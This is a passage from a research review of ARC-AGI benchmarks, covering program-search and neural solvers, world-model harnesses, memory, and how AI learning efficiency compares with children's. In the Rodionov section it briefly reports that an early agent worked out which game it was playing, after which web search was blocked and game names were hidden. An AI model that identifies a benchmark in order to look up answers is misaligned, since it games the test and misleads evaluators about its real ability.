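These systems did better than people on the puzzles people find hardest and worse than people on the ones they find easiest. Apparently, some rules that are simple to write in Python are difficult for a person, and some that are easy for a person are complicated to write in Python.

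Li and colleagues concluded that neither better program search nor more training in direct prediction was likely to get much further alone, and that AI needs representations that are neither purely symbolic nor purely neural. Contest results at the time supported this view. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the best entries using only one method scored around 40 percent, and all the top scores came from combinations. But direct prediction has since improved more than Li and colleagues expected. Hu and colleagues' vision networks, which predict grids directly, reached 60.4 percent on the same public puzzles a year later. Li and colleagues had themselves pointed out that the two methods should in theory converge with enough training data.

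### Solvers built on programs

Methods that use only programs also improved. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025), by Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, describes SOAR, in which a language model writes many candidate programs for a puzzle and revises the most promising ones. SOAR then trains the model on its own attempts, including the failures. For example, the model might answer the frame puzzle with a program that always returns the dot on the left. That program is wrong for the frame puzzle but correct for a different puzzle whose answer is the left-hand dot, so SOAR can add that puzzle and its solution to the training data.

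After several rounds, SOAR solved 52 percent of the public test puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, both much larger models, solved 8 and 21 percent by writing programs. SOAR worked without a special language of grid operations or a set of human solutions to learn from.

Several later systems also let a language model improve a population of candidate programs. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that this doubled or tripled the scores of cheap models on ARC-AGI-2 and reached 95 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rules don't have to be written in code. Favole and colleagues recount that Jeremy Berman first evolved Python programs and then switched to instructions in plain English. The English version scored 79.6 percent on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 53.6 percent for the Python version, but the English version also used a newer model.

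Symbolica (2026) offers a more direct comparison from its own tests on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Each model either reasoned in words or worked in a framework where it could write and run code:

| Model | Reasoning in words | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 85% |

The framework removed between 26 and 30 percent of the errors in each case, although the gain looks much smaller for the stronger models. Code doesn't account for all of this reduction, because the framework also lets a model call copies of itself to solve parts of the problem.

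AlexNot, at the other extreme, has no neural network. Case and Danger built it to find out how much symbols can do without deep learning, and describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It searches for the programs that best compress a puzzle's examples, varying and selecting them over many rounds. Hand-written detectors for patterns based on core knowledge guide the search. AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (13.33 percent), and each puzzle took about 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035.

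That is a low score by the standards of 2026, but AlexNot needs so little compute that it adds almost none when combined with another solver. Combined with the neural solver that won the 2025 contest with 24.03 percent, it scored 31.53 percent on the competition leaderboard. The exact gain is uncertain because the two scores may come from different hidden puzzles, but an improvement is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that programs and direct prediction solve different puzzles.

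A system by Dyachenko falls between these approaches. A language model writes a first batch of programs, and a genetic algorithm then varies them without using the model again. Favole and colleagues report that on 60 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the model's programs solved two and the genetic search solved four more. So a symbolic search can improve on a network's suggestions, though starting from weak ones, it left 54 puzzles unsolved.

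Frieder's coding-agent entry, which scored 87.22 percent on the provisional leaderboard, shows how much a strong language model improves this kind of search. The entry revises its agents' answers by working on the output grids, so the final answer may differ from what any of their programs produced. Frieder also trained the model with reinforcement learning on recordings of such agents working, and one of the selected entries used the resulting weights. On ARC-AGI-3, the agents keep files of the rules they have confirmed and rejected for each game.

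Frieder's conclusion that there is "no silver bullet" is mostly about engineering, but it also bears on symbols. Frieder's entry writes programs, as AlexNot does. The two differ largely in the quality of their guesses, which in Frieder's entry come from a network that had 176 billion parameters before compression.

### Does a network that writes code vindicate symbols?

When a neural network writes a program to solve a problem, a supporter of symbols can point out that the answer comes from an explicit program, with variables and loops, which an ordinary computer runs exactly. An opponent can reply that the hard part was thinking of the program, which the neural network did. Both are right, and they disagree partly about which step counts as the abstraction. If abstraction means finding what several cases share, most of it happens before the program exists.

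The case against requiring explicit symbols and programs is stronger on whether machines need code. On ConceptARC, o3 did no better on the text puzzles with Python than without it, and GPT-5.4 apparently solved the scrambled-alphabet problems without a code tool. Code seems to help with harder puzzles, as in Symbolica's tests, but people also use pencil and paper for long sums and can understand addition without them.

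However, a reasoning model that writes "take the dot inside the frame" is using explicit symbols even if it never writes Python. Words are symbols, and the model can reread them, reject them and combine them in new ways. Hu and colleagues' networks write nothing between the puzzle and the answer, so a machine can solve a good share of ARC-AGI-1 without writing down any rule. The systems that solve nearly all of it are language models that write out their reasoning. Written symbols may explain why they solve more, though these models are also vastly larger.

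Fodor and Pylyshyn had always allowed that a network might implement a symbol system, so they could accept the findings of Yang, McCoy and their colleagues about symbols inside the network. Many later advocates of symbols made the much stronger claim that developers must build the symbolic machinery in. If training produces roles, variables and binding by itself, then abstract thought may well need symbols, but engineers don't have to build them in.

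The remaining argument for building symbols in is that learned symbols are only approximate. In a conventional program, a variable works the same way whatever fills it. GPT-5.2 scored lower on ARC when Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with other symbols. The network's variables may have kept traces of what had filled them, or the network may only have had trouble reading the unfamiliar grids. Repeating the copying test of Yang and colleagues on ARC puzzles, once with digits and once with the replacement symbols, could show which explanation is right.

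## Must a reasoner build and remember a model of its world by acting in it?

The solver of a grid puzzle looks for a rule that fits examples somebody else has chosen, while a toddler with a new toy has to produce the examples by pressing, shaking and dropping it. Some researchers think that machines also need to learn by acting and observing the results. This would let a reasoner build a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the reasoner's own actions.

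### What one action can show

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has long argued that young children learn about causes much as scientists do, by experimenting. In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (The Humanist Review, 2026), she discusses what machines still lack through three stories about intelligence, one about a digital child.

In one well-known experiment, published in 2007, Laura Schulz, Gopnik and Clark Glymour showed preschoolers a box with a switch and two gears. With the switch on, both gears turned. Gear A might be driving gear B, or B might be driving A, and if they start at the same instant, nobody can tell which by watching. Let A and B stand for each gear turning. Whatever someone records,

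P(A) · P(B | A) = P(B) · P(A | B).

The left side describes a toy in which A makes B turn, and the right side describes one in which B makes A turn. Since the two sides are always equal, even hours of watching would support both explanations equally.

Taking gear A off the box and flipping the switch shows which gear drives the other. B will stay still if A drives it, and turn as before if B drives A. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the chance that B turns after this intervention as P(B | do(not A)). It can differ from P(B | not A), the chance that B is turning when someone notices that A is not. The preschoolers could work out from such evidence which gear drove the other, and children who played freely with the toy produced similar evidence themselves.

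A learner can also get this evidence by watching someone else take the gear off. Text contains many records of what happened when people changed something, from recipes to laboratory reports, so a language model can learn a lot about causes without acting. The case for acting is much stronger in situations that nobody has described, because the reasoner has to produce the evidence itself.

### What went wrong in spring 2026

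ARC-AGI-3 deliberately creates such situations by not telling the player what the keys do or how to win. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored only 0.43 percent and 0.18 percent on the semi-private set. ARC Prize wrote a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

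The most common error was noticing what an action did without working out how it fitted into the game. In one game, the player has to reproduce a picture by turning a bucket and dipping it in paint. By its sixth move, Opus had seen that one key turned the bucket and another poured or dipped paint, but it never worked out that it had to combine these actions to reproduce the picture.

The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks, and wasted its moves on that theory.

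The third error was to win a level without learning the game. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 moves using the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough to win anyway. The second level required the player to push things and match shapes, and Opus never recovered. Like someone watching the gears, it had two possible explanations and did not test the one it chose.

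When the models failed, Opus tended to stick to a false theory, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea without committing to it. In a game about reflections, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but then moved on to theories based on Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* predicted that the analysis would support critics who say that language models follow statistical patterns and don't build causal models. The examples fit that criticism, but the Foundation didn't report how often each error occurred. It also had to run GPT-5.5 in a special mode to see the model's reasoning, so the official score comes from different runs.

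### Writing the game down as a program

Within three months, models were completing nearly all the public games with the help of harnesses that made them build a world model explicitly. The best known is Schema, the harness with which Zeng, Wang and colleagues reached 99 percent. It has the model work through four steps:

1. Turn the grid into a state. The model replaces the 4,096 cells with objects and variables, such as "player at row 5, column 2" and "door closed".
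2. Write the rules as a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. One rule might be that "up" moves the player one row unless a wall is in the way.
3. Run the program on every move made so far and compare its predictions with what happened. If the player once stayed put on open floor, the program is missing something.
4. Search inside the program for a series of actions that reaches the goal, then carry it out in the game while checking each prediction.

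The third step catches rules that contradict the record but cannot distinguish between rules that fit it. Suppose the door opened on the tenth move, just as the player stepped on a yellow cell. "Yellow opens the door" and "the door opens after ten moves" both fit the record. To find out which is right, the model has to restart the level and make ten moves without stepping on the yellow cell.

A good player can sometimes combine such a test with progress in the game. Miessler's *I Played ARC-AGI-3 With My Own Method* describes an agent with two theories about an enemy chasing it. The agent planned a winning sequence in which move 21 would also test the theories, because under one of them that move would kill the agent.

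With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 percent on the public games, compared with 13 percent in the official harness. The 99 percent score came from Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Both Schema scores are somewhat inflated, because when a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it with a stronger model or a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Developers can also study the public games while they build a harness. ARC Prize said in March that the public set was easier than the semi-private one and now says it is harder, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public set in the official harness.

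*Schema* (2026) tests which parts of the harness matter. The full system scored 72.9 percent, compared with 58.8 when the model described the rules in prose instead of a program, and 59.2 without the planning step. In one game without the check against past moves, the model's change to its program improved predictions on the current level but cut the program's agreement with the whole history from 97.7 to 65.2 percent. Planning mattered even when the rules were right. On one level where the program had passed all 252 checks, the agent without the planner worked out its routes by hand and needed 233 actions instead of 65.

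### Does the world model have to be a program?

Schema's results suggest that a program is better than prose, but a more detailed comparison gives a less clear answer. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, built four versions of one coding agent. The first kept a description of the game in prose. The second also had to maintain a program, and the third received regular prompts to simplify that program. The fourth also had to reproduce every recorded frame exactly, down to the last cell, and had ready-made tools for checking this. All four could write and run code whenever they liked. These are their scores on the 25 public games:

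| Model and reasoning effort | Prose | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

Just having to maintain a program helped in only one row. The checked version came first in every row, though it used 1.8 to 3.3 times the resources of the prose version. The advantage seems to come more from the checking, and the tools supplied for it, than from the code. This is compatible with Schema's result, because Schema's program was also checked.

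Each score comes from a single run of each game, so the small gaps may be chance. The checked version scored 4.8 percent on one game with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, but between 48 and 100 percent on the same game in the other three settings.

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains why checking is easier with code. Unlike a rule in prose, a script can be run against the recorded history, and a mismatch shows that the rule needs revision. An early version of that agent kept its memory in prose and repeatedly condensed it, from 2,416 entries to 106. Scripts also suit the benchmark because testing a theory on old moves doesn't affect the score, while every new move counts against it. Where trying something carries little penalty and thinking is slow, a simple experiment might be better.

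Stronger models need the program less. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum effort, Rodionov's prose version completed every public level and used 41 percent fewer actions than the human baseline. NVIDIA reports that AVO, a general coding agent running Claude Opus 5, also completed all 183 levels, although it has no separate layer for building a world model. AVO took 6,624 actions, compared with the human total of 17,135 that Rodionov gives. *Tycho* (2026) describes an agent that decides when to build, repair, use or bypass an executable model, and that also scored 100 percent.

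Playing these games therefore does not require an explicit program, though it probably requires a world model in the broader sense. It is hard to see how a player could need so few actions without predicting their effects. AVO's model could be making these predictions in its reasoning, without having been asked to write them in a fixed form.

All of these systems used models released after the public games, so the games may have been in the models' training data. Rodionov hid the games' names and blocked web search because an agent in an early version of the setup had found out which game it was playing. These precautions make it harder for a model to look up a solution, but it might still recognise a game from the screen.

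### World models nobody asked for

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra did much of this without Schema. ARC Prize found that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking a game's state and planning moves. ARC Prize doesn't give models a tool for running code by default, so Astra apparently had to work through its rules in its reasoning.

Claude Opus 5 had done something similar in July. The Decoder reported that the model translated games into algebraic notation and came up with equations for reflection, which the testers had not seen a model do before.

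A model that writes good rules and plays well may not be using the rules to choose its moves. Researchers could test this by secretly swapping the effects of two keys in Astra's notes mid-game. If the model then pressed the wrong key, it was relying on the notes. If it played as before, the notes mostly described its play rather than guiding it. The notes were probably useful, since Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median human tester, but the published results don't include such a test.

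### Remembering what one has learned

A player cannot work out what a key does from a single frame. That information is only in the history of the game, so any solver of these games needs some kind of memory to carry it from one move to the next.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score roughly tripled in July when OpenAI kept the model's earlier reasoning and summarised its old history instead of deleting it. Until then, the model had spent a long time on every action and made little progress. OpenAI trains its models with both retained reasoning and summarised history, so the model had not trained for the conditions in the official harness.

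OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two changes, so *When the harness decides success* (2026) aims to split the gap between the Foundation's two harnesses into its components for one model.

GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that extra thinking can partly make up for missing memory. In the Standard harness, where only the model's notes survive, its score rose from 38.6 percent at medium effort to 62.7 percent at maximum effort. In the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's reasoning, it scored between 98 and 100 percent at every setting from medium up. More effort also cut the cost of the Standard runs from about $48,000 to $26,000 because the model needed fewer actions.

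Forgetting may also explain some of the failures in the spring. A player that loses its reasoning after every move will naturally keep reconsidering what kind of game it is playing, as GPT-5.5 did. But forgetting doesn't explain Opus's failure well, because Opus kept its teleport theory for too long.

*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) comes closest to measuring the effects of memory and world models separately. With GPT-5.5, an agent that had both a memory system and instructions for building a world model scored 50.2 percent on the public games. The score fell to 38.4 percent when plain text files replaced the memory system, and to 41.7 percent when the memory system stayed but more general instructions about testing hypotheses replaced the world-model instructions. The memory system and the world-model instructions seem to help by roughly similar amounts, though each score comes from one run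 of the 25 games.

An agent can store its memory outside the text that the model reads at each step. *PRO-LONG* (2026) keeps a complete log of the game this way and lets the model search it with code. This agent matched or beat the best earlier results on the public games while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens, as measured by cost.

The scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games show how much depends on what surrounds a model:

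| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept and history summarised | 38.3% |
| NVIDIA's agent with memory and world-model instructions | 85.1% |
| Schema | 95.4% |
| Rodionov's agent, prose description | 96.0% |
| Rodionov's agent, checked program | 98.8% |

The biggest jump, from 38 to 85 percent, came with a setup that let the model run code and store what it learned. But such tools are not enough by themselves. An entry from May on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* gave memory and code execution to an agent called OpenClaw and scored only 5.2 percent.

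### Is the harness part of the reasoner?

These results have started a dispute about what a harness contributes. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the Foundation excluded custom harnesses from its official leaderboard. According to The Decoder, its reason was that the test should measure the model's intelligence, not the human intelligence that went into building a system around it. On this view, Schema supplies what the model lacks, because people worked out that a player should define a state, write down rules, check them and plan, and the model only followed that procedure.

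Supporters of harnesses can answer that such a procedure contains nothing about any particular game. Rodionov's templates, for example, include no rules, layouts or solutions. They describe how to investigate, as a science teacher might, and the model still has to discover how the game works. But a student who needs the teacher's instructions every time has not yet learned to investigate, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol did far better with such instructions than without them.

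OpenAI's objection was different. Its two settings contain no advice for the model, so if they raise the score, the official harness must have prevented the model from using something it already had. The Decoder reported that François Chollet largely accepted this argument. He considers harnesses off limits if people made them for the benchmark or built in knowledge of its format, but he allows general settings that any customer can use. By this standard, the settings OpenAI changed are acceptable, while Rodionov's agent, which comes with tools for reproducing the game's grids, probably is not.

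Chollet's distinction doesn't settle what a reasoner consists of, though it is a sensible rule for a leaderboard. NVIDIA argues that the model is only one component of an agent, and that memory, tools and the ability to recover from mistakes belong to the whole system. This seems right at least for memory. A language model's weights ordinarily don't change while it plays, so whatever it learns about a game has to be stored in the text it reads or in files. The harness manages both, and even the Standard harness has to pass the model's notes from one move to the next. The human testers kept their memories too, and a person who forgot every thought after each move would also do badly.

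An AI model can learn to follow the procedure for building a world model without being prompted, as Astra's rules and shorthand suggest. Too much help may also get in the way. Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize of the 2026 contest with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. Faisal notes that the team found hand-crafted tools made the model worse and letting it improvise worked better. So Schema's steps may have been something that people had to supply in July and that the best models supplied for themselves by September.

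### Beyond the coloured grids

The games suit this kind of reasoner unusually well because they proceed in turns, the harness can record everything that happens, and a correct program can predict every cell. Nobody could write a program that reproduces every detail of a kitchen, and Rodionov notes that longer and noisier environments might give quite different results.

Some evidence comes from other tasks. NVIDIA first used AVO to speed up the code that runs AI models on graphics chips, a task in which the agent has to change something and measure the effect. Over seven days, it explored more than 500 directions and produced code up to 10.5 percent faster than FlashAttention-4, a leading hand-optimised program. This is learning by intervention, but on a subject well covered in models' training data. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card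 game released after the model's training data ends. The first Slay the Spire is much older, so the model may have learned a good deal in training about how such games work.

Memory also matters in LOCA-bench, a test cited in *When the harness decides success*. The task stays the same while the amount of information the agent has to handle grows. Agents did worse as it grew, and better context management helped substantially.

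The same problem affects neural networks that generate a simulated place frame by frame as someone walks through it. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) uses models that can take in only the last 128 steps, so they lose any room the visitor left before then. A harness records the whole visit and gives the model a condensed walk through every room seen so far. It works with all four model designs tested, without retraining. Although these networks already predict what the visitor will see next, they still need an external record of the rooms the visitor has left.

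None of these tests shows whether a reasoner has to choose its own actions or only needs to see what actions do. Researchers could find out by letting one copy of a model explore a new game while a second copy reads the complete record of the first copy's moves. Both would then play the next level. If the second copy did just as well, acting would matter only as a way of getting evidence, and a good enough record could replace it. If the first copy did better, the benefit would probably come from testing its own theories, such as whether the yellow cell or the tenth move had opened the door.

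## Must abstraction be learned from as little experience as people have?

GPT-6 Astra needs fewer moves than most people to learn a new game, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count what the model learned before the game began. Some researchers think this leaves out the most important thing about human abstraction, which is that people learn so much from so little experience. A fair comparison would have to count what each learner started with as well as what it saw during the game.

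### Chollet's formula

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form,

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience).

Skill is the score the system ends up with. Chollet measures the other three terms as fractions of the shortest program that does the task well enough:

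- Priors are the part of that program that the system already contains when it starts.
- Experience is the part that the training data supplies. Only relevant information that is new to the learner counts. If a fast learner gets everything from ten lessons and a slow one needs a hundred, the other ninety count as experience only for the slow one.
- Generalisation difficulty is the part still missing from the simplest solution that works perfectly in training, even with the system's starting knowledge added. It is zero if the test only repeats the training.

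Suppose learners A and B both end up solving 90 percent of a game's levels, and both start with a tenth of the solution. A gets another two tenths from playing a few levels and has to work out the other seven tenths itself. B practises on hundreds of similar levels, which supply eight tenths, so it has only one tenth left to work out.

A: 0.9 × 0.7 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2.1

B: 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) = 0.1

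By this measure A is 21 times as intelligent as B, although their scores are the same.

A language model does most of its learning in pretraining, the long first stage of training on text. It makes little difference whether pretraining is classed as priors or experience, because the formula adds the two together. It matters more that the formula counts only relevant information. It hardly penalises a model for having read thousands of recipes before playing a game about coloured cells, so the size of the training data exaggerates the model's disadvantage. Nobody can say by how much, because there is no general way to compute the length of the shortest program.

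Chollet also wrote in 2019 that nobody should use such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes, since developers could then "buy" a high score. By that standard, a language model's ARC score is weak evidence of how its intelligence compares with a person's. Researchers who want to compare learning efficiency must use cruder measures, such as counts of words, hours and puzzles.

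### What a child hears and what a model reads

Children take in about 10 million words in their first two to five years and about 100 million by age 12, according to *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025). *Think Twice* (2026) reports that the Metis-1.6 language models were trained on about 805 billion tokens. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 600 billion words, or 6,000 times what a child takes in by age 12.

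Metis-1.6 is not one of the leading models. The companies that make those don't usually publish such figures, and theirs are probably larger.

Children and Metis also learn from different kinds of input. A child hears "ball" while looking at one or reaching for it, and a word count doesn't include what the child sees and does. Metis got 31 percent of its text in two later phases that concentrated on material such as mathematics, science, software and formal proofs. This gave it a great deal of practice with explicit reasoning that no toddler gets.

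### Learning from a camera on a child's head

Researchers have trained networks on recordings of children's experience to find out what the networks can learn from it. In 2024, Vong and colleagues used 60 hours of video from a camera worn by a single child. One part of their network turned each video frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for the spoken words. Training made the two lists more alike if the frame and the words occurred together and less alike if they didn't. Over many scenes, the list for "ball" should come to resemble the lists for frames with balls in them.

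The network could then match words to pictures, including photographs of objects it had never seen. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) describes a follow-up with seven times as much data, which used recordings of three children aged 6 to 32 months. The method worked again, though accuracy varied from child to child.

In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) used much more data, 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. Their best network chose the right picture out of four 81.6 percent of the time, but its visual part had already learned from about 1.7 billion internet images. Networks whose visual part had learned only from the children's videos did far worse, though still better than the 25 percent expected from guessing.

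Both kinds of visual network could sort the clean test photographs almost perfectly, but they differed in how well they learned words from cluttered scenes at home. So the network could learn names fairly well from a child's experience only with the help of visual knowledge that it had failed to learn from that same experience.

By an AI model's ratings, only about 10 percent of the frames in the recordings showed what the speaker was talking about. When Frank and colleagues trained their best network on just those frames, its score rose to 88.8 percent. A learner that can tell which moments matter may therefore need much less data. Children get some help with this from noticing where an adult is looking.

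One-year-olds recognise few of the tested words, even though they have already been awake for more hours than the networks' training data covers. In their second year, children improve much faster than the networks do with more data. This looks like learning to learn, one of the ingredients on Lake and colleagues' list, though better vision or memory could also explain it.

### The BabyLM contest

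BabyLM, a contest that began in 2023, does something similar with text. Its main tracks allow at most 10 million or 100 million words, which a model may go through ten times, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). The rules don't limit computing power. Many of the tests concern grammar. One of them, BLiMP, uses 67 sets of sentence pairs to check whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, such as "the cats sleep", than to the ungrammatical one, "the cats sleeps".

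The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide changed during training. Several other strong entries also learned by filling in hidden words, and some combined this with predicting the next word. The 2026 round goes beyond English (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026).

The contest has scientific as well as practical aims. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) quotes the contest's organisers as hoping to find out which factors let people learn language so efficiently. The results so far are mixed. The organisers raised the share of training text that resembles what children hear from 39 percent to 70 percent, but *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites a study in which speech addressed to children didn't consistently help models learn grammar in English, French or German.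 In the study of fleeting memory, a network with humanlike fading memory learned language better but became worse at predicting how long people take to read.

None of these experiments tests abstraction the way ARC does. A network that recognises an unfamiliar ball has learned to ignore its colour and the room it is in, which is a simple form of abstraction. But neither the word-matching test nor BLiMP requires a network to work out a new rule from three examples. A more relevant test would train a network on what a seven-year-old has heard and seen, then give it the letter-string problems on which seven- to nine-year-olds scored over 60 percent in Stevenson and colleagues' study.

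### Small networks that have seen only puzzles

Other researchers have trained small networks only on ARC puzzles, without any childhood-like experience. Chollet and colleagues report that one such network, CompressARC, learns only from the puzzle it is trying to solve, has 76,000 parameters (adjustable weights), and takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single graphics card.

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Jolicoeur-Martineau, keeps a draft of the answer and a separate list of numbers for intermediate work. It updates the list several times, uses it to improve the draft, and repeats this process up to 16 times. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by the developer mvakde, describes an ordinary small transformer that learned from about 1,000 puzzles in an hour and a half.

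| Network | What it learned from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | The puzzle at hand | 20–34% | 4% |
| mvakde's transformer, restricted | The puzzle at hand | 20% | not given |
| mvakde's transformer | About 1,000 puzzles | 44% | 7% |
| TRM | ARC and ConceptARC puzzles | 45% | 8% |

The larger training sets include the worked examples of the test puzzles but not their answers. Critics called this training on the test, but, as mvakde replies, any solver is supposed to see the examples. A better objection, which mvakde accepts in part, is that a person meets one new puzzle at a time, while these networks train on all of them together.

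Learning from other puzzles matters a great deal for the score. Mvakde's transformer fell from 44 to 20 percent when it could learn from only one puzzle at a time. CompressARC also solved 20 percent of the evaluation puzzles, and TRM solved 19.6 percent when Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck trained it this way. Three quite different networks thus score about 20 percent when they learn from a single puzzle, so much of what the larger systems learn must come from other puzzles. Hu and colleagues' visual network did better because of its built-in knowledge of space.

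The small parameter counts that Chollet and colleagues emphasise are a poor guide to how little these networks learned. According to mvakde, TRM's count of 7 million leaves out more than 100 million other parameters, which mostly store a separate list of numbers for each puzzle. TRM's recursion is not essential either, since mvakde's transformer did almost as well without it. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise found that a non-recursive network was already competitive on ARC-AGI-1.

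Newer versions have improved on TRM. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and the best network in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* reached 59.5 and 11.67 percent. That network's ARC-AGI-1 score is very close to the human average of 60.2 percent that Hu and colleagues cite.

None of this required as much language or vision as a child gets, so a system can learn to solve a good share of ARC-AGI-1 from little data. But every example these networks saw was an ARC puzzle. In Chollet's terms, almost all of their data was relevant, whereas people spend very little of their lives on anything like ARC. The networks also do badly on ARC-AGI-2, where puzzles combine more rules. Case and Danger's AlexNot scored slightly higher there than the networks did, without any training, but its hand-written pattern detectors would count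 as priors.

Using less data can also mean using more computing. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a 150-million-parameter network trained on several large collections of ARC-style puzzles. The network solved 29.5 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in under a second each, while CompressARC takes 20 minutes per puzzle.

### Test-time training, step by step

Many of the contest systems combine earlier practice with test-time training, which adjusts the network to each new puzzle. It usually goes like this:

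1. Start with a network that has already trained on other puzzles.
2. Make many altered copies of the new puzzle's examples by rotating them, mirroring them or swapping their colours.
3. Train the network for a short time to produce the output of each example from its input.
4. Have the network solve several altered versions of the test grid, undo the alterations, and submit the answers that come up most often.
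5. Restore the original weights before the next puzzle.

The altered copies help eliminate unintended rules. In the puzzle with the frame and the dots, the first example has a 2 inside the frame and a 7 outside, so "take the lower number" gives the right answer. Swapping those two colours puts the 7 inside, and that rule then gives the wrong answer.

The third step need not change the whole network. *ARCANA*, a puzzle solver that shares its name with the benchmark of far analogies, leaves a table of weights W as it is and trains two much thinner tables, A and B:

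W′ = W + (α/r)BA,

where r is 8 and α is a constant. If W had 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, A and B would have only 16,000 numbers between them instead of a million. *ARCANA* adjusts them in 50 steps, using the eight ways to rotate or mirror a grid.

Test-time training can work with a few examples because so much training has come before it. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 contest with 24.03 percent on ARC-AGI-2, used test-time training, but Vahdati and colleagues report that the year's winners also needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples. The average human tester scored 60 percent on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without any such practice. Vahdati and colleagues conclude that machine reasoning is still tied to knowledge, which fits NVARC well. This doesn't show that human reasoning is free of knowledge, since the testers had decades of other experience.

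### Didn't evolution supply people with data too?

One reply to these comparisons is that people don't start from nothing either. Natural selection shaped their brains over hundreds of millions of years. On this view, pretraining does for a model what evolution and childhood together did for a person.

Chollet answers that evolution passes on very little information. It can record only what affected survival and stayed the same for long enough, which is why people share most of their core knowledge with other animals. The size of the human genome supports this, since its roughly 3 billion letters hold at most 750 megabytes, and only some of that concerns the brain. By comparison, the text that Metis-1.6 trained on would take up about 3,000 gigabytes.

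But that comparison isn't quite fair, because the genome holds only what evolution kept, while the training text is everything the model read. Chollet's formula counts the knowledge people are born with, but not all the lives it took for evolution to find it. By the same logic, it should count what a model's weights retain about a task, not every page of its training data. The model would probably still start with much more than a baby, but the gap would be much smaller than 6,000 to 1.

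A more practical reply is that pretraining happens once, and afterwards the model can learn one new thing after another from very little. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the hidden games when ARC Prize let it keep only its own notes, which is evidence for this. Chollet's own account of education partly supports this argument. A ten-year-old who had learned only how to get the most candy would be badly educated. Chollet points out that children also play games and learn apparently useless facts, which prepare them for situations nobody can foresee.

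This is a good answer for anyone who wants a problem solved, but it works only as far as the earlier training prepares the model for the new task. The public doesn't know how many invented games OpenAI used. The company could settle much of this by training a version of Astra without any games and counting how many more actions it needed on new ones. A small increase would mean the model had learned something general from its other data, while a steep one would mean its speed on new games depended on long practice with similar ones.

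### Is the missing ingredient a training signal?

Most of the proposals so far concern how much data a learner gets or what its designers build in. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) blame the kind of data. Text and images record what people did but omit most of the thinking that led to it. They call this thinking cognitive dark matter because, like dark matter in astronomy, it has visible effects but is hard to observe. It includes monitoring one's own work, switching strategy, learning throughout life, and coming up with new explanations.

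For example, they asked three leading models of late 2025 to write a web page for practising three chess positions in which one move gives checkmate. The models could program the board but often set up impossible positions. A coding agent could have checked the positions with a chess library it had already loaded, but it didn't, even after repeated feedback.

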